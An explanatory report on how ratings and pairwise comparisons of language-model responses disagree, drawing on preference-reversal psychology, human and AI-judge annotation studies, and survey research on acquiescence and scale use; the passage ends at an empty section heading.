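Annotators usually see one response when they give a single rating, and always see at least two when they make a comparison. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation. The difference matters even when the question stays the same. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries. In the study, 116 students saw one or both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each.

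| Students who saw | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |
| Only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |

Most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but they knew that a torn cover was bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its condition. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that a quality that is hard to judge alone gains influence when people see the options together. The $4 gap between the groups that each saw one dictionary wasn't statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.1), but the change in the gap when students saw both was.

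Hsee then made the reversal appear or disappear by changing how much people knew about one quality. He asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. He described sound quality by total harmonic distortion, a measure few students understood. He told some students only that lower distortion was better, and told others the range among players on the market as well, from 0.002% to 0.012%.

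| What students knew about distortion | Saw both: clearer sound / more discs | Saw one: clearer sound / more discs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | $228 / $204 | $212 / $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the range | $222 / $186 | $222 / $177 |

Once students could tell a good distortion figure from a bad one, they preferred the player with the clearer sound whether they saw one player or both. This is the best evidence for Hsee's explanation, because he changed only what the students knew.

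A rating can contain almost no information about a quality that the rater cares about but can't place on a scale. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 after seeing her mark on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of marks gave her an average of 5.13 if her mark was 1,100 and 5.84 if it was 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible marks gave her averages of 3.04 and 8.30.

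Hsee and colleagues also describe a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White that is closer to the choice between annotation formats. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split more acceptable. Hsee and colleagues argue that equality is easy to judge alone, while $600 is hard to judge without another sum to compare it with. Bazerman and others later suggested instead that people rating one settlement follow what they want, which is equal treatment, while people comparing two follow what they think they should do, which is to take the larger sum. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain the neighbour experiment, but it doesn't explain why information about distortion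 removed the reversal for CD players.

The 1971 betting results may also be partly due to separate evaluation, since students saw the bets in pairs when choosing and one at a time when pricing. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004) varied the presentation and the task independently. Whether choosing or pricing, people preferred the riskier bets when they evaluated bets separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them jointly. This suggests that how the bets were presented mattered more than whether people were choosing or pricing.

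Whether people are asked to choose or to rate can affect which qualities they favour, even when they see all the options together. Hsee and colleagues report that Nowlis and Simonson (1997) showed shoppers the same set of products and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. Choosers favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while raters favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Showing two AI responses together and asking for a score on each would therefore remove one cause of disagreement between scores and comparisons, but probably not all of them.

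### A hypothetical pair of responses

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a five-year, $10,000 loan at 6% a year, with interest charged monthly on the remaining balance. One response gives the correct figure, $193.33, in a cramped paragraph. The other explains loans in clear, friendly steps but gets $216.67 because it charges interest on the full $10,000 for all five years. An annotator who could judge each quality properly would give the following marks out of 7.

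| Response | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 | 3 |
| Fluent | 4 | 6 |

Suppose also that the annotator's overall judgment is *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × fluency. The accurate response wins when *w* is above 0.6. The numbers are invented to illustrate how each mechanism works.

**Prominence.** The annotator thinks accuracy matters most, and gives it a weight of 0.5 when rating but 0.7 when comparing. When rating, the annotator gives the accurate response 4.5 and the fluent one 5.0. When comparing, the annotator values them at 5.1 and 4.6, and so chooses the accurate response.

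**Evaluability.** This time *w* stays at 0.7, but an annotator who sees one response at a time can't tell whether its payment figure is right, and gives either response a 5 for accuracy. The ratings are 4.4 for the accurate response and 5.3 for the fluent one. When the responses are side by side, the annotator sees that the figures conflict and checks them. The values become 5.1 and 4.6, so the accurate response wins again.

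**Compatibility.** Neither accuracy nor fluency comes in points from 1 to 7, so the experiments with bets give no firm prediction about which one ratings would favour. But if the annotation tool showed an automatic readability score out of 7, annotators might start from it and adjust too little, which would raise the fluent response's rating. An automatic accuracy score would raise the accurate response's rating in the same way.

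Prominence and evaluability both favour the accurate response in comparisons here, but only because accuracy is both the most important quality and the harder one to judge alone. A loan officer might instead spot the wrong figure at once but notice clumsy writing only next to something better. If the loan officer rated each response separately, with a weight *w* of 0.5 on accuracy and a fluency mark of 4.5 for both, the accurate response would score 5.25 and the fluent one 4.25. Comparing the responses would reveal the difference in fluency, and the fluent response would win by 5.0 to 4.5 if *w* stayed at 0.5. If comparing also raised *w* to 0.7, the accurate response would win by 5.1 to 4.6.

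| Most important quality | Harder to judge alone | Prominence makes comparisons favour | Evaluability makes comparisons favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Accurate response | Accurate response |
| Accuracy | Fluency | Accurate response | Fluent response |
| Fluency | Accuracy | Fluent response | Accurate response |
| Fluency | Fluency | Fluent response | Fluent response |

The third row might describe a wedding speech that contains an obscure historical claim. None of the experiments shows which effect is stronger when the two conflict, so we can't say in general that comparisons reward style or that ratings do. Which format rewards style depends on what the annotators know and what they think the task is for. This is one reason researchers have had to measure reversals on language-model responses directly.

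### Which answer is the considered one

One way to find people's considered judgments is to show them their own reversals and ask what they think. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 students from their third experiment. One student had chosen the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 500 to 650. In his interview, he said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

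The interviewers explained to students who were reluctant to change their answers how someone could exploit them. Suppose a student thinks the long shot is worth 550 points and the safe bet 400, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 400. The student has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six of the 11 students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after hearing about this trick, and two refused.

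Most of these students didn't stand by the inconsistency. But the interviewers pressed harder each time a student resisted, so some may simply have given in. The article also doesn't report whether they changed their choices or their prices, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

The case for side-by-side judgment is that it gives people more information and makes them face trade-offs. Hsee (1998) asked students how much they would pay for a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, or for a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. Among students who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set offered more, even though buyers of the larger one could throw the broken pieces away. Students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one. An annotator who sees only one response could make the same mistake if it answers the question fully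 and then adds a clumsy paragraph that the user could skip.

Hsee and colleagues mention another parallel, from research on teaching, in which students rated slick lecturers with little to say above duller ones who covered the material in depth. In 1984, Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge a lecturer's delivery without a comparison but have no standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that comparing lectures would make the difference in content easier to see. This was only a prediction, but fluent language model responses with little content would pose the same problem.

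One argument for scoring responses separately is that a user usually sees only one. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who compares two loudspeakers and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home there is nothing to compare it with, so the shopper no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly cabinet every day. Annotators who compare two responses may likewise reward a small difference in polish or detail that no user would notice.

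The philosopher Jay Jian argues in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (2025) that a comparison can distort how people see an option as well as magnify real differences. Someone who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol may think a Jaguar qualifies when it stands next to a very cheap Kia, but not when considering it alone. They are disappointed once they have bought the Jaguar and forgotten the Kia. Jian claims that separate judgments avoid this error, though they may still contain others. The problem would be serious for any quality with a minimum standard, such as whether medical advice is safe to follow, because mediocre advice can look safe next to reckless advice.

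Scores given side by side have a related weakness. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes research by Hsee in which two below-average products seemed more appealing when people compared them than when they saw each alone. In two studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives and Context Effects* (2017), adding a third option changed the preference reversal between joint and separate evaluation, so a response's place in a ranking may partly depend on which other responses the annotator saw.

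*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) points out that experiments on reversals can't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better, but they make an exception when the aim is a good experience that people will have without a comparison. That exception fits some qualities of a response much better than others. A slight difference in warmth probably shouldn't count for much if users can't notice it without seeing two responses side by side. But a wrong loan payment figure harms the borrower even if they never see the right one, so the judgment of an annotator who compared and checked the two figures should carry more weight than a score given without knowing that anything was wrong.

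## Experiments on language-model responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early direct test of how often ratings and comparisons disagree about AI responses, which the experiments with bets and consumer goods can't show. It reported disagreement on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format, and later studies suggest that much of the rest is inconsistency that would also appear within a single format.

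### The 60% figure

Bansal and colleagues took about 5,200 prompts from three public collections. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five responses to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, rated the responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 500 of the pairs. Four workers rated each response on its own, and four workers compared each pair. Everyone had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment.

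To compare the formats, the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-scoring response, or a tie if the scores were equal. They pooled the answers of three workers in each format. The results for people were as follows, as shares of all 500 pairs.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first response | Comparison: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
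| **Ratings: first response** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second response** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Adding up the cells separates mild disagreements from outright reversals, and the same can be done for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |

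The two formats therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people judged them and 58% when the AI did. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But they gave opposite winners in only about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for the AI judge.

The number of ties depends heavily on how the researchers collected and pooled the answers. About 80% of responses scored above 4, which leaves few whole numbers to separate them. In the paper's printed examples, the researchers average three workers' scores and round the result, so a response with scores of 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one that got 5 from all three. For comparisons, the researchers discouraged ties by labelling the button "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". GPT-3.5-Turbo had no tie option when comparing responses. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if its answer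 changed.

Some of the reversals also depend on small margins. In one printed example, the raters' average scores were 6.0 and 6.7, rounded to 6 and 7. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the lower-rated one, so a single changed vote would have removed the reversal. Across the dataset, the two responses' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 points when they gave opposite winners.

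People who use the same format also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the pooled answer of three others and found 62.7% agreement, which looks far better than the 40.6% between formats. But the 62.7% includes half a point for every pair that only one side called a tie, and the 40.6% doesn't. Scored in the same way, agreement between the formats would be

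40.6 + ½ × 45.0 = 63.1%.

On this measure, the two formats agreed about as well (63.1%) as one worker agreed with three others in the same format (62.7%). The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the 63.1% compares pooled answers. Pooling removes some noise, so two pooled sets of comparisons would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. Half points also raise the score, since unrelated answers with the same shares of ties and winners would score about 56%. The format may well have affected people's answers, but probably much less than 60% suggests.

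The human data can't show how large the effect was, because different people answered in each format. According to an appendix, 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others gave the comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on judging paintings, mistakenly describes them as the same annotators. The two groups' answers gave opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, but this doesn't show that anyone reversed their own preference.

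The study's AI feedback is better evidence on this point because the same model answered in both formats. A GPT-3.5-Turbo comparison had a winner only if the model picked the same response in both orders, so these were its steadier answers. Even so, when its ratings also had a winner, the two formats disagreed on 38% of pairs. Changing the model's settings made little difference. With ties included, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs, which was somewhat better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

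Bansal and colleagues also tried a format between the two, in which people saw both responses together and gave each a score from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the original ratings on 58% of pairs, almost as often as the comparisons had. Seeing the responses together could have changed people's judgments, as it did in the psychology experiments, or it could equally be that any second round of answers would have differed on nearly 60% of pairs. They didn't collect a second round of ordinary ratings, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

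### Which qualities each format favoured

According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people can rate denser responses higher yet prefer accuracy when they compare responses. The body of the paper describes an example of the opposite, in which people comparing responses preferred one for its density and raters penalised it.

The annotators didn't mention density in their explanations for this example. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling that named PersonX and PersonY once each. Neither response contained a blank. Raters gave the shorter response 4, 4 and 5, and the longer one 2, 1 and 2, complaining that the longer one repeated the names and exceeded the word limit. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the longer one. One found it easier to answer, and the other wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out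 of it" while the shorter one was "kind of boring".

A plausible explanation is that the raters checked each response against the instructions, while the people comparing the two responses saw that both had failed and chose on other grounds. If so, the formats differ in what they capture, but the evidence is only one pair of responses and a handful of annotators.

The wider data don't support a general claim about density either. In comparisons, the responses people preferred averaged 49.5 words, the same as the ones they rejected, and contained almost the same number of different words. Ratings didn't rise steadily with length. The study therefore doesn't establish which qualities people favor when rating and which they favor when comparing.

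### The format used for testing

A disagreement between formats matters most if it changes which model a developer would choose. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They then generated 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new prompts and used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring response. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers calculated the win rate, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows the gain in win rate over picking one of Alpaca's responses at random.

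| Responses selected by | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

When people evaluated responses by comparing them, the reward model trained on comparisons appeared twice as useful as the one trained on ratings. That advantage disappeared when people rated the responses instead, with the rating-trained model ahead by 0.7 points. This lead is too small to be meaningful, since a win rate over 553 prompts has a margin of error of up to about four points.

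One possible cause was that one reward model had learned to predict scores and the other to predict winners. To test this, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models by the same method, using a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large. When GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated responses by comparing them, the model trained on original comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on converted ratings won 45%. When it evaluated by rating, the comparison-trained model lost by 42% to 46%. The difference therefore seems to have come from the feedback itself.

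A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may thus see an improvement that a test with ratings would not show. The experiment doesn't show which test comes closer to what users would want on reflection. It also used AI feedback for training, so it can't establish that reward models trained on human ratings and comparisons would diverge in the same way.

### The same people in both formats

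In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 graduate students, trained them for an hour and gave them prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The students rated each response in 720 pairs from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they also chose the better response in each pair or said they had no preference. Two students judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

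The study reports strict agreement, which requires identical answers, and soft agreement, which also accepts pairs where either answer was a tie. Subtracting strict agreement from soft agreement gives the following breakdown.

| | Two people, both rating | Two people, both comparing | One person, rating and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Tie in one answer only | 32% | 22% | 28% |
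| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons give cleaner data than ratings, as developers often assume. Annotators who compared responses gave identical answers slightly more often than those who rated them, but they also picked opposite winners more often, and the agreement scores corrected for chance were nearly equal. Agreement is only one aspect of quality, since annotators may all favour the same superficial feature, but it is the one on which comparisons are supposed to do better.

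The last column is the best available estimate of how often individuals reverse their own preferences between formats. The two formats produced opposite winners in 12% of all pairs. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the students tied in both formats, but its other figures imply that between 17% and 23% of the pairs with a winner in both formats had opposite winners. That is well below the 34% in the earlier study, where the people also differed between formats.

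Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, because people agreed with themselves across formats less than they agreed with each other within one format. But this is true only after the researchers remove the pairs on which two annotators disagreed most, which by construction raises agreement between annotators. In the full data, one person using two formats agreed with themselves at least as well as two people using the same format agreed with each other.

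Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided annotators in one format also did so in the other. That is roughly twice what chance would produce, so some items are contentious in both formats. The overlap may be low partly because each item had just two annotators, so one careless answer could make an item look contentious.

Again, it is unknown how often people would change their answers if they repeated the same task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a rough benchmark from a study of personalised responses. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. If the students were about as consistent, repeating a comparison would have produced nearly as many changed answers as switching formats did.

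Comparisons produced better agreement than ratings in one study where the same annotators used both formats. Zhao and colleagues asked 15 art experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a measure where 1 means that all the experts put the paintings in the same order, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once per quality, which would favour comparisons, although the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. The result may not carry over to language models. The experts judged pictures and made enough comparisons to rank the full set, while most preference datasets for language models contain only one or a few comparisons per response.

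### Comparing responses to different prompts

Changing how a comparison is set up can change its result, even without a switch to ratings. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, then asked people and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses to different prompts and decide which answered its own prompt better. The study collected no ratings, so it doesn't test ratings against rankings, but it does show preferences that ordinary comparisons leave out.

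Some of the new pairs matched a response that had won its original comparison with one that had lost. Averaged across people and the AI judge, the earlier winner failed to win 48% of these pairs, losing about 19% and tying about 29%. One would expect this if some winners were only the better of two poor responses and some losers were good responses paired with better ones.

In other pairs, both responses had won or both had lost, so the original data gave no reason to prefer either. Judges still picked a winner in 71% of these. In one example, a user asked why their dog kept scratching, and a response that blamed dry skin and suggested a bath lost to one that recommended a vet. Another user asked for chili recipes, and a response that claimed to have no experience of cooking lost to one that asked what kind of chili they wanted. When annotators compared the two losing responses, they preferred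 the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

A rating would have recorded that difference directly. Comparing responses across prompts recovers some of it without requiring annotators to decide what a 5 means. With ChatGPT as the judge, a model trained on both kinds of comparison outperformed one trained only on ordinary comparisons by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues. The method suits some pairs better than others. The paper gives the example of a response about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, where an annotator would have to weigh helpfulness against harm to say which is better.

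### Lawyers and long documents

*JudgmentBench* tests whether either format identifies the responses that researchers designed to be better. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions that asked for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs for some tasks, and for others scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts wrote for the task. A rubric score adds up points for specific criteria, unlike an overall rating from 1 to 7.

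When the lawyers compared answers, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked that answer higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than guessing. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different intended quality earned the same number of points. The criteria may have missed what made the better answers better, or lawyers may recognise good work more easily when they see it beside something worse.

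Length complicates both explanations. The answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent answer before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards, the effect of length is half the drop:

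(70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points.

On this estimate, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer only 57% of the time if length had been balanced. That is 7.0 points above chance, down from 20.3, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The gap between comparisons and rubrics would also look much smaller. Some of this association may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues that matter. The researchers ran this check only on comparisons, so it doesn't show whether length had a similar influence on the rubric scores.

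### AI judges that score or compare

AI judges, too, can score one response lower than another and then prefer the lower-scored one in a direct comparison, which *TrustJudge* (2025) calls score-comparison inconsistency. The reasons for this conflict are easier to investigate in an AI judge because it can answer the same question hundreds of times in either format.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant changes of style affect comparisons or ratings more. They used four open Llama and Qwen models as judges and recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The rewritten response overtook the original winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when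 the judges scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost equal effects.

Scores may resist changes in style only because they barely respond to anything. When both responses followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. The identical scores were correct here, because the task was to judge formatting alone. But scoring that produces so many ties could also miss real differences.

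Tripathi and colleagues checked for this by creating responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. When the style was unchanged, both formats usually identified the response that followed the instructions. When the faulty response was made more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, while the scores stayed about as accurate.

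Scores distinguish less well between responses when all of them are good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of strong responses, with 50 comparisons of each pair and 50 separate scores for each response. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners in the comparisons, but an average of 13.6% of their choices went against their own majority verdict.

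Yagubyan takes this as a sign that comparisons exaggerate tiny differences, but the scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show real ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same crowding in other judges, which often gave both the preferred and the rejected response high scores, so ties were common. The instability also came mostly from a minority of pairs. In the median pair, only 4% to 6% of verdicts went against the majority. A judge that consistent is probably responding to a real difference between the responses, although one of the two models may have been responding to their order.

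In *JudgmentBench*, all eight AI judges identified the intended better answer on the legal tasks more often by comparing answers than by scoring them against the rubric. The length problem applies here too, since nearly all the better answers were longer. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that comparisons worked poorly on software tasks. The best methods picked the right outcome for about 65% of pairs of translated code, most were right for less than 50%, and many verdicts changed when the responses swapped places.

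These results conflict less than they seem to. A judge can check formatting instructions against a single response, so seeing a second one helps little and can let style influence the judgment. It is harder to judge from one response how thorough a legal analysis should be, so comparison helps, as Hsee's evaluability hypothesis predicts for people. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of the studies varied how easily AI judges could assess a quality from a single response, and the rubric in *JudgmentBench* differs from a simple score in other ways.

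The studies agree more clearly that automated judgments are less reliable when two responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that an AI judge is less consistent and disagrees with people more on these close pairs, which often matter least for working out which models are better overall. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that AI judges and reward models tracked human judgments less well on responses of similar quality, whether people had scored the responses separately or compared them. Close pairs matter more for training than for ranking models, because a reward model learns from each pair and responses sampled from the same model are often close in quality.

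## Collecting ratings: acquiescence and differences in scale use

The experimenters in the previous section converted ratings into preferences by treating a 6 as better than a 5, even when different people might have given the two scores. This works only if annotators use the scale in roughly the same way. Survey researchers have measured several habits that make a score depend on who gives it.

### Four habits

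| Habit | What the person does | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agrees with statements whatever they say | Agrees that a response is honest and also that it is misleading |
| Leniency | Gives high marks to everything | Has a higher average than others who scored the same responses |
| Extreme answers | Prefers the ends of the scale | Gives many 1s and 7s |
| Midpoint answers | Stays near the middle | Gives many 4s |

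Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can only occur when annotators have a statement to agree with. A request to score accuracy from 1 to 7 doesn't contain one, so the nearest equivalent in quality scores is leniency, the tendency to rate responses favorably. The two can bias ratings in opposite directions. If a form asks whether "this response is misleading", an acquiescent annotator agrees, which counts against the response, while a lenient one disagrees.

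A pattern in the last column doesn't prove that an annotator has a rating habit. Someone who gives many 7s may have rated many excellent responses. Many 4s may come from a cautious annotator, from mediocre responses, or from satisficing, since Krosnick lists the neutral point among the "safe" answers that people give to avoid effort.

### A model of scale use

A simple model separates the person from the response:

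*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*.

Here *r* is the score that person *i* gives response *j*, and *q* is the response's judged quality, with zero for an average response. The offset *a* is the score the person gives an average response, the stretch *b* is how widely they spread their scores, and *e* is error. Lenient people have a high offset. People who give extreme answers have a large stretch, and people who keep to the midpoint have a small stretch and an offset near 4. The model assumes that everyone sees the same quality in a response, so if one person values warmth and another values precision, their disagreement ends up in the error term.

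Suppose two annotators both think response A is better than response B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 7 | 6 |
| Strict annotator | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a strict annotator would give response A a 3 and response B a 2, while a lenient annotator would give them a 7 and a 6. If both annotators score both responses, A averages 5 and B averages 4. But if the strict annotator scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, the dataset contains a 3 for A and a 6 for B. A reward model trained on these scores would learn that B is better, because the 4-point difference between the annotators outweighs A's 1-point advantage. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses, so their strictness or leniency affects both equally.

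Assigning responses to annotators at random helps only if enough people score each response. Suppose annotators' offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, A is 1 point better than B, and there is no other error. If one randomly chosen annotator scores A and another scores B, B gets the higher score 24% of the time. With four annotators for each response, B gets the higher average 8% of the time.

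### How common acquiescence is

Krosnick's review describes several ways of measuring acquiescence. In one, people hear no question and guess which answer the experimenter has in mind. They guess "agree" much more often than "disagree". In another, researchers present a statement and its opposite. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%.

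Acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, among tired people and on difficult questions, as the satisficing explanation predicts. But people who care less about the topic don't acquiesce more, although the same explanation predicts that they would. Some researchers think people defer to an interviewer of higher status, but only about half the studies found more acquiescence among people of lower status. A person's tendency to agree on one set of agree/disagree questions correlates at only 0.34 with their tendency on another set in the same session, so a short screening test probably wouldn't identify acquiescent annotators reliably.

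The size of the effect also depends on where researchers recruit respondents. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated a 2020 experiment in which people judged political claims true or false. Each person saw either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, chosen at random. Acquiescence is the gap between the share who endorse the claim and the share who reject its negation. The gap was 14.7 percentage points in the original survey and 11.7 when Cruz and colleagues used the same online platform in 2025, but 4.9 on a higher-quality panel.

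Hill and Roberts's original analysis found the most acquiescence among less educated people. Cruz and colleagues discovered that 14 respondents without a recorded education level had been entered as −3105, and Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction. In the corrected data, self-described postgraduates acquiesced most. The pattern appeared again on the same platform but not on the better panel, where education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom misreported their education, produced this pattern, though a weaker version remained among people who passed every attention check. Developers who recruit annotators online for their claimed expertise could have the same problem, since annotators may get more work by claiming a degree.

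### Asking about the quality itself

A form can avoid acquiescence by asking about a quality directly and offering answers that describe its degree. For example, it can ask "How honest is this response?", with answers from "not at all honest" to "completely honest", instead of asking whether annotators agree that "this response is honest". Survey researchers call this an item-specific question.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) give two further reasons to prefer item-specific questions in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. First, an agree/disagree question adds a step, because people must judge the quality and then translate that judgment into a degree of agreement. Second, disagreement is ambiguous. Someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are unhappy or because they are always happy.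 Similarly, two annotators might both disagree that a response is "fairly detailed", one because they find it sketchy and the other because they find it exhaustive.

Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. People answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart. The researchers modelled each answer as a combination of the person's opinion, an effect of the format and random error. They defined an answer's quality as the share of its variation that the opinion explains. Quality equals reliability (the share of variation that isn't random error) times validity (the share of the remaining variation that the opinion explains).

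| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Whom the country should let in | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The job experiment used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of an agree/disagree scale. In both immigration experiments, most of the gap came from validity, as we would expect if people have personal habits in answering agree/disagree questions. One such habit is acquiescence, and another is how a person interprets "strongly disagree", which some people read as a statement of confidence and others as a position at the far end of the scale.

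A third question about doctors, on whether they keep the whole truth from patients, worked badly in every format, with a quality of 0.21 in the item-specific version and 0.20 and 0.48 in the two agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues think most people didn't know the answer. Annotators who can't check a medical claim are in a similar position, and better wording won't give them the knowledge they lack.

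In three of the four experiments, the item-specific questions came first, when people were fresher. The job experiment reversed the order, and the item-specific questions still did better. In the experiment on whom to let in, one group answered the item-specific questions again in the later questionnaire. The questions' quality fell from 0.85–0.89 to 0.76–0.77, which narrowed the gap but left most of it.

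Ipsos (2022) also objects that many experiments changed both the question format and the type of scale, because agreement scales usually run between two opposites, while item-specific scales usually run from none of a quality to a lot of it. The experiment on the effects of immigration largely avoids this problem. Its item-specific scales also ran between opposites, such as "bad for the economy" and "good for the economy", and the difference was still large.

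Other researchers disagree about how strong the overall case for item-specific questions is. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) review the research in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions* and recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. UWSC, a survey centre at the University of Wisconsin, calls the evidence for them "more mixed than one might expect". The choice is still fairly easy for annotation, because when a form already names a quality, its designers can ask annotators for the level of that quality without extra work.

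### Differences between countries

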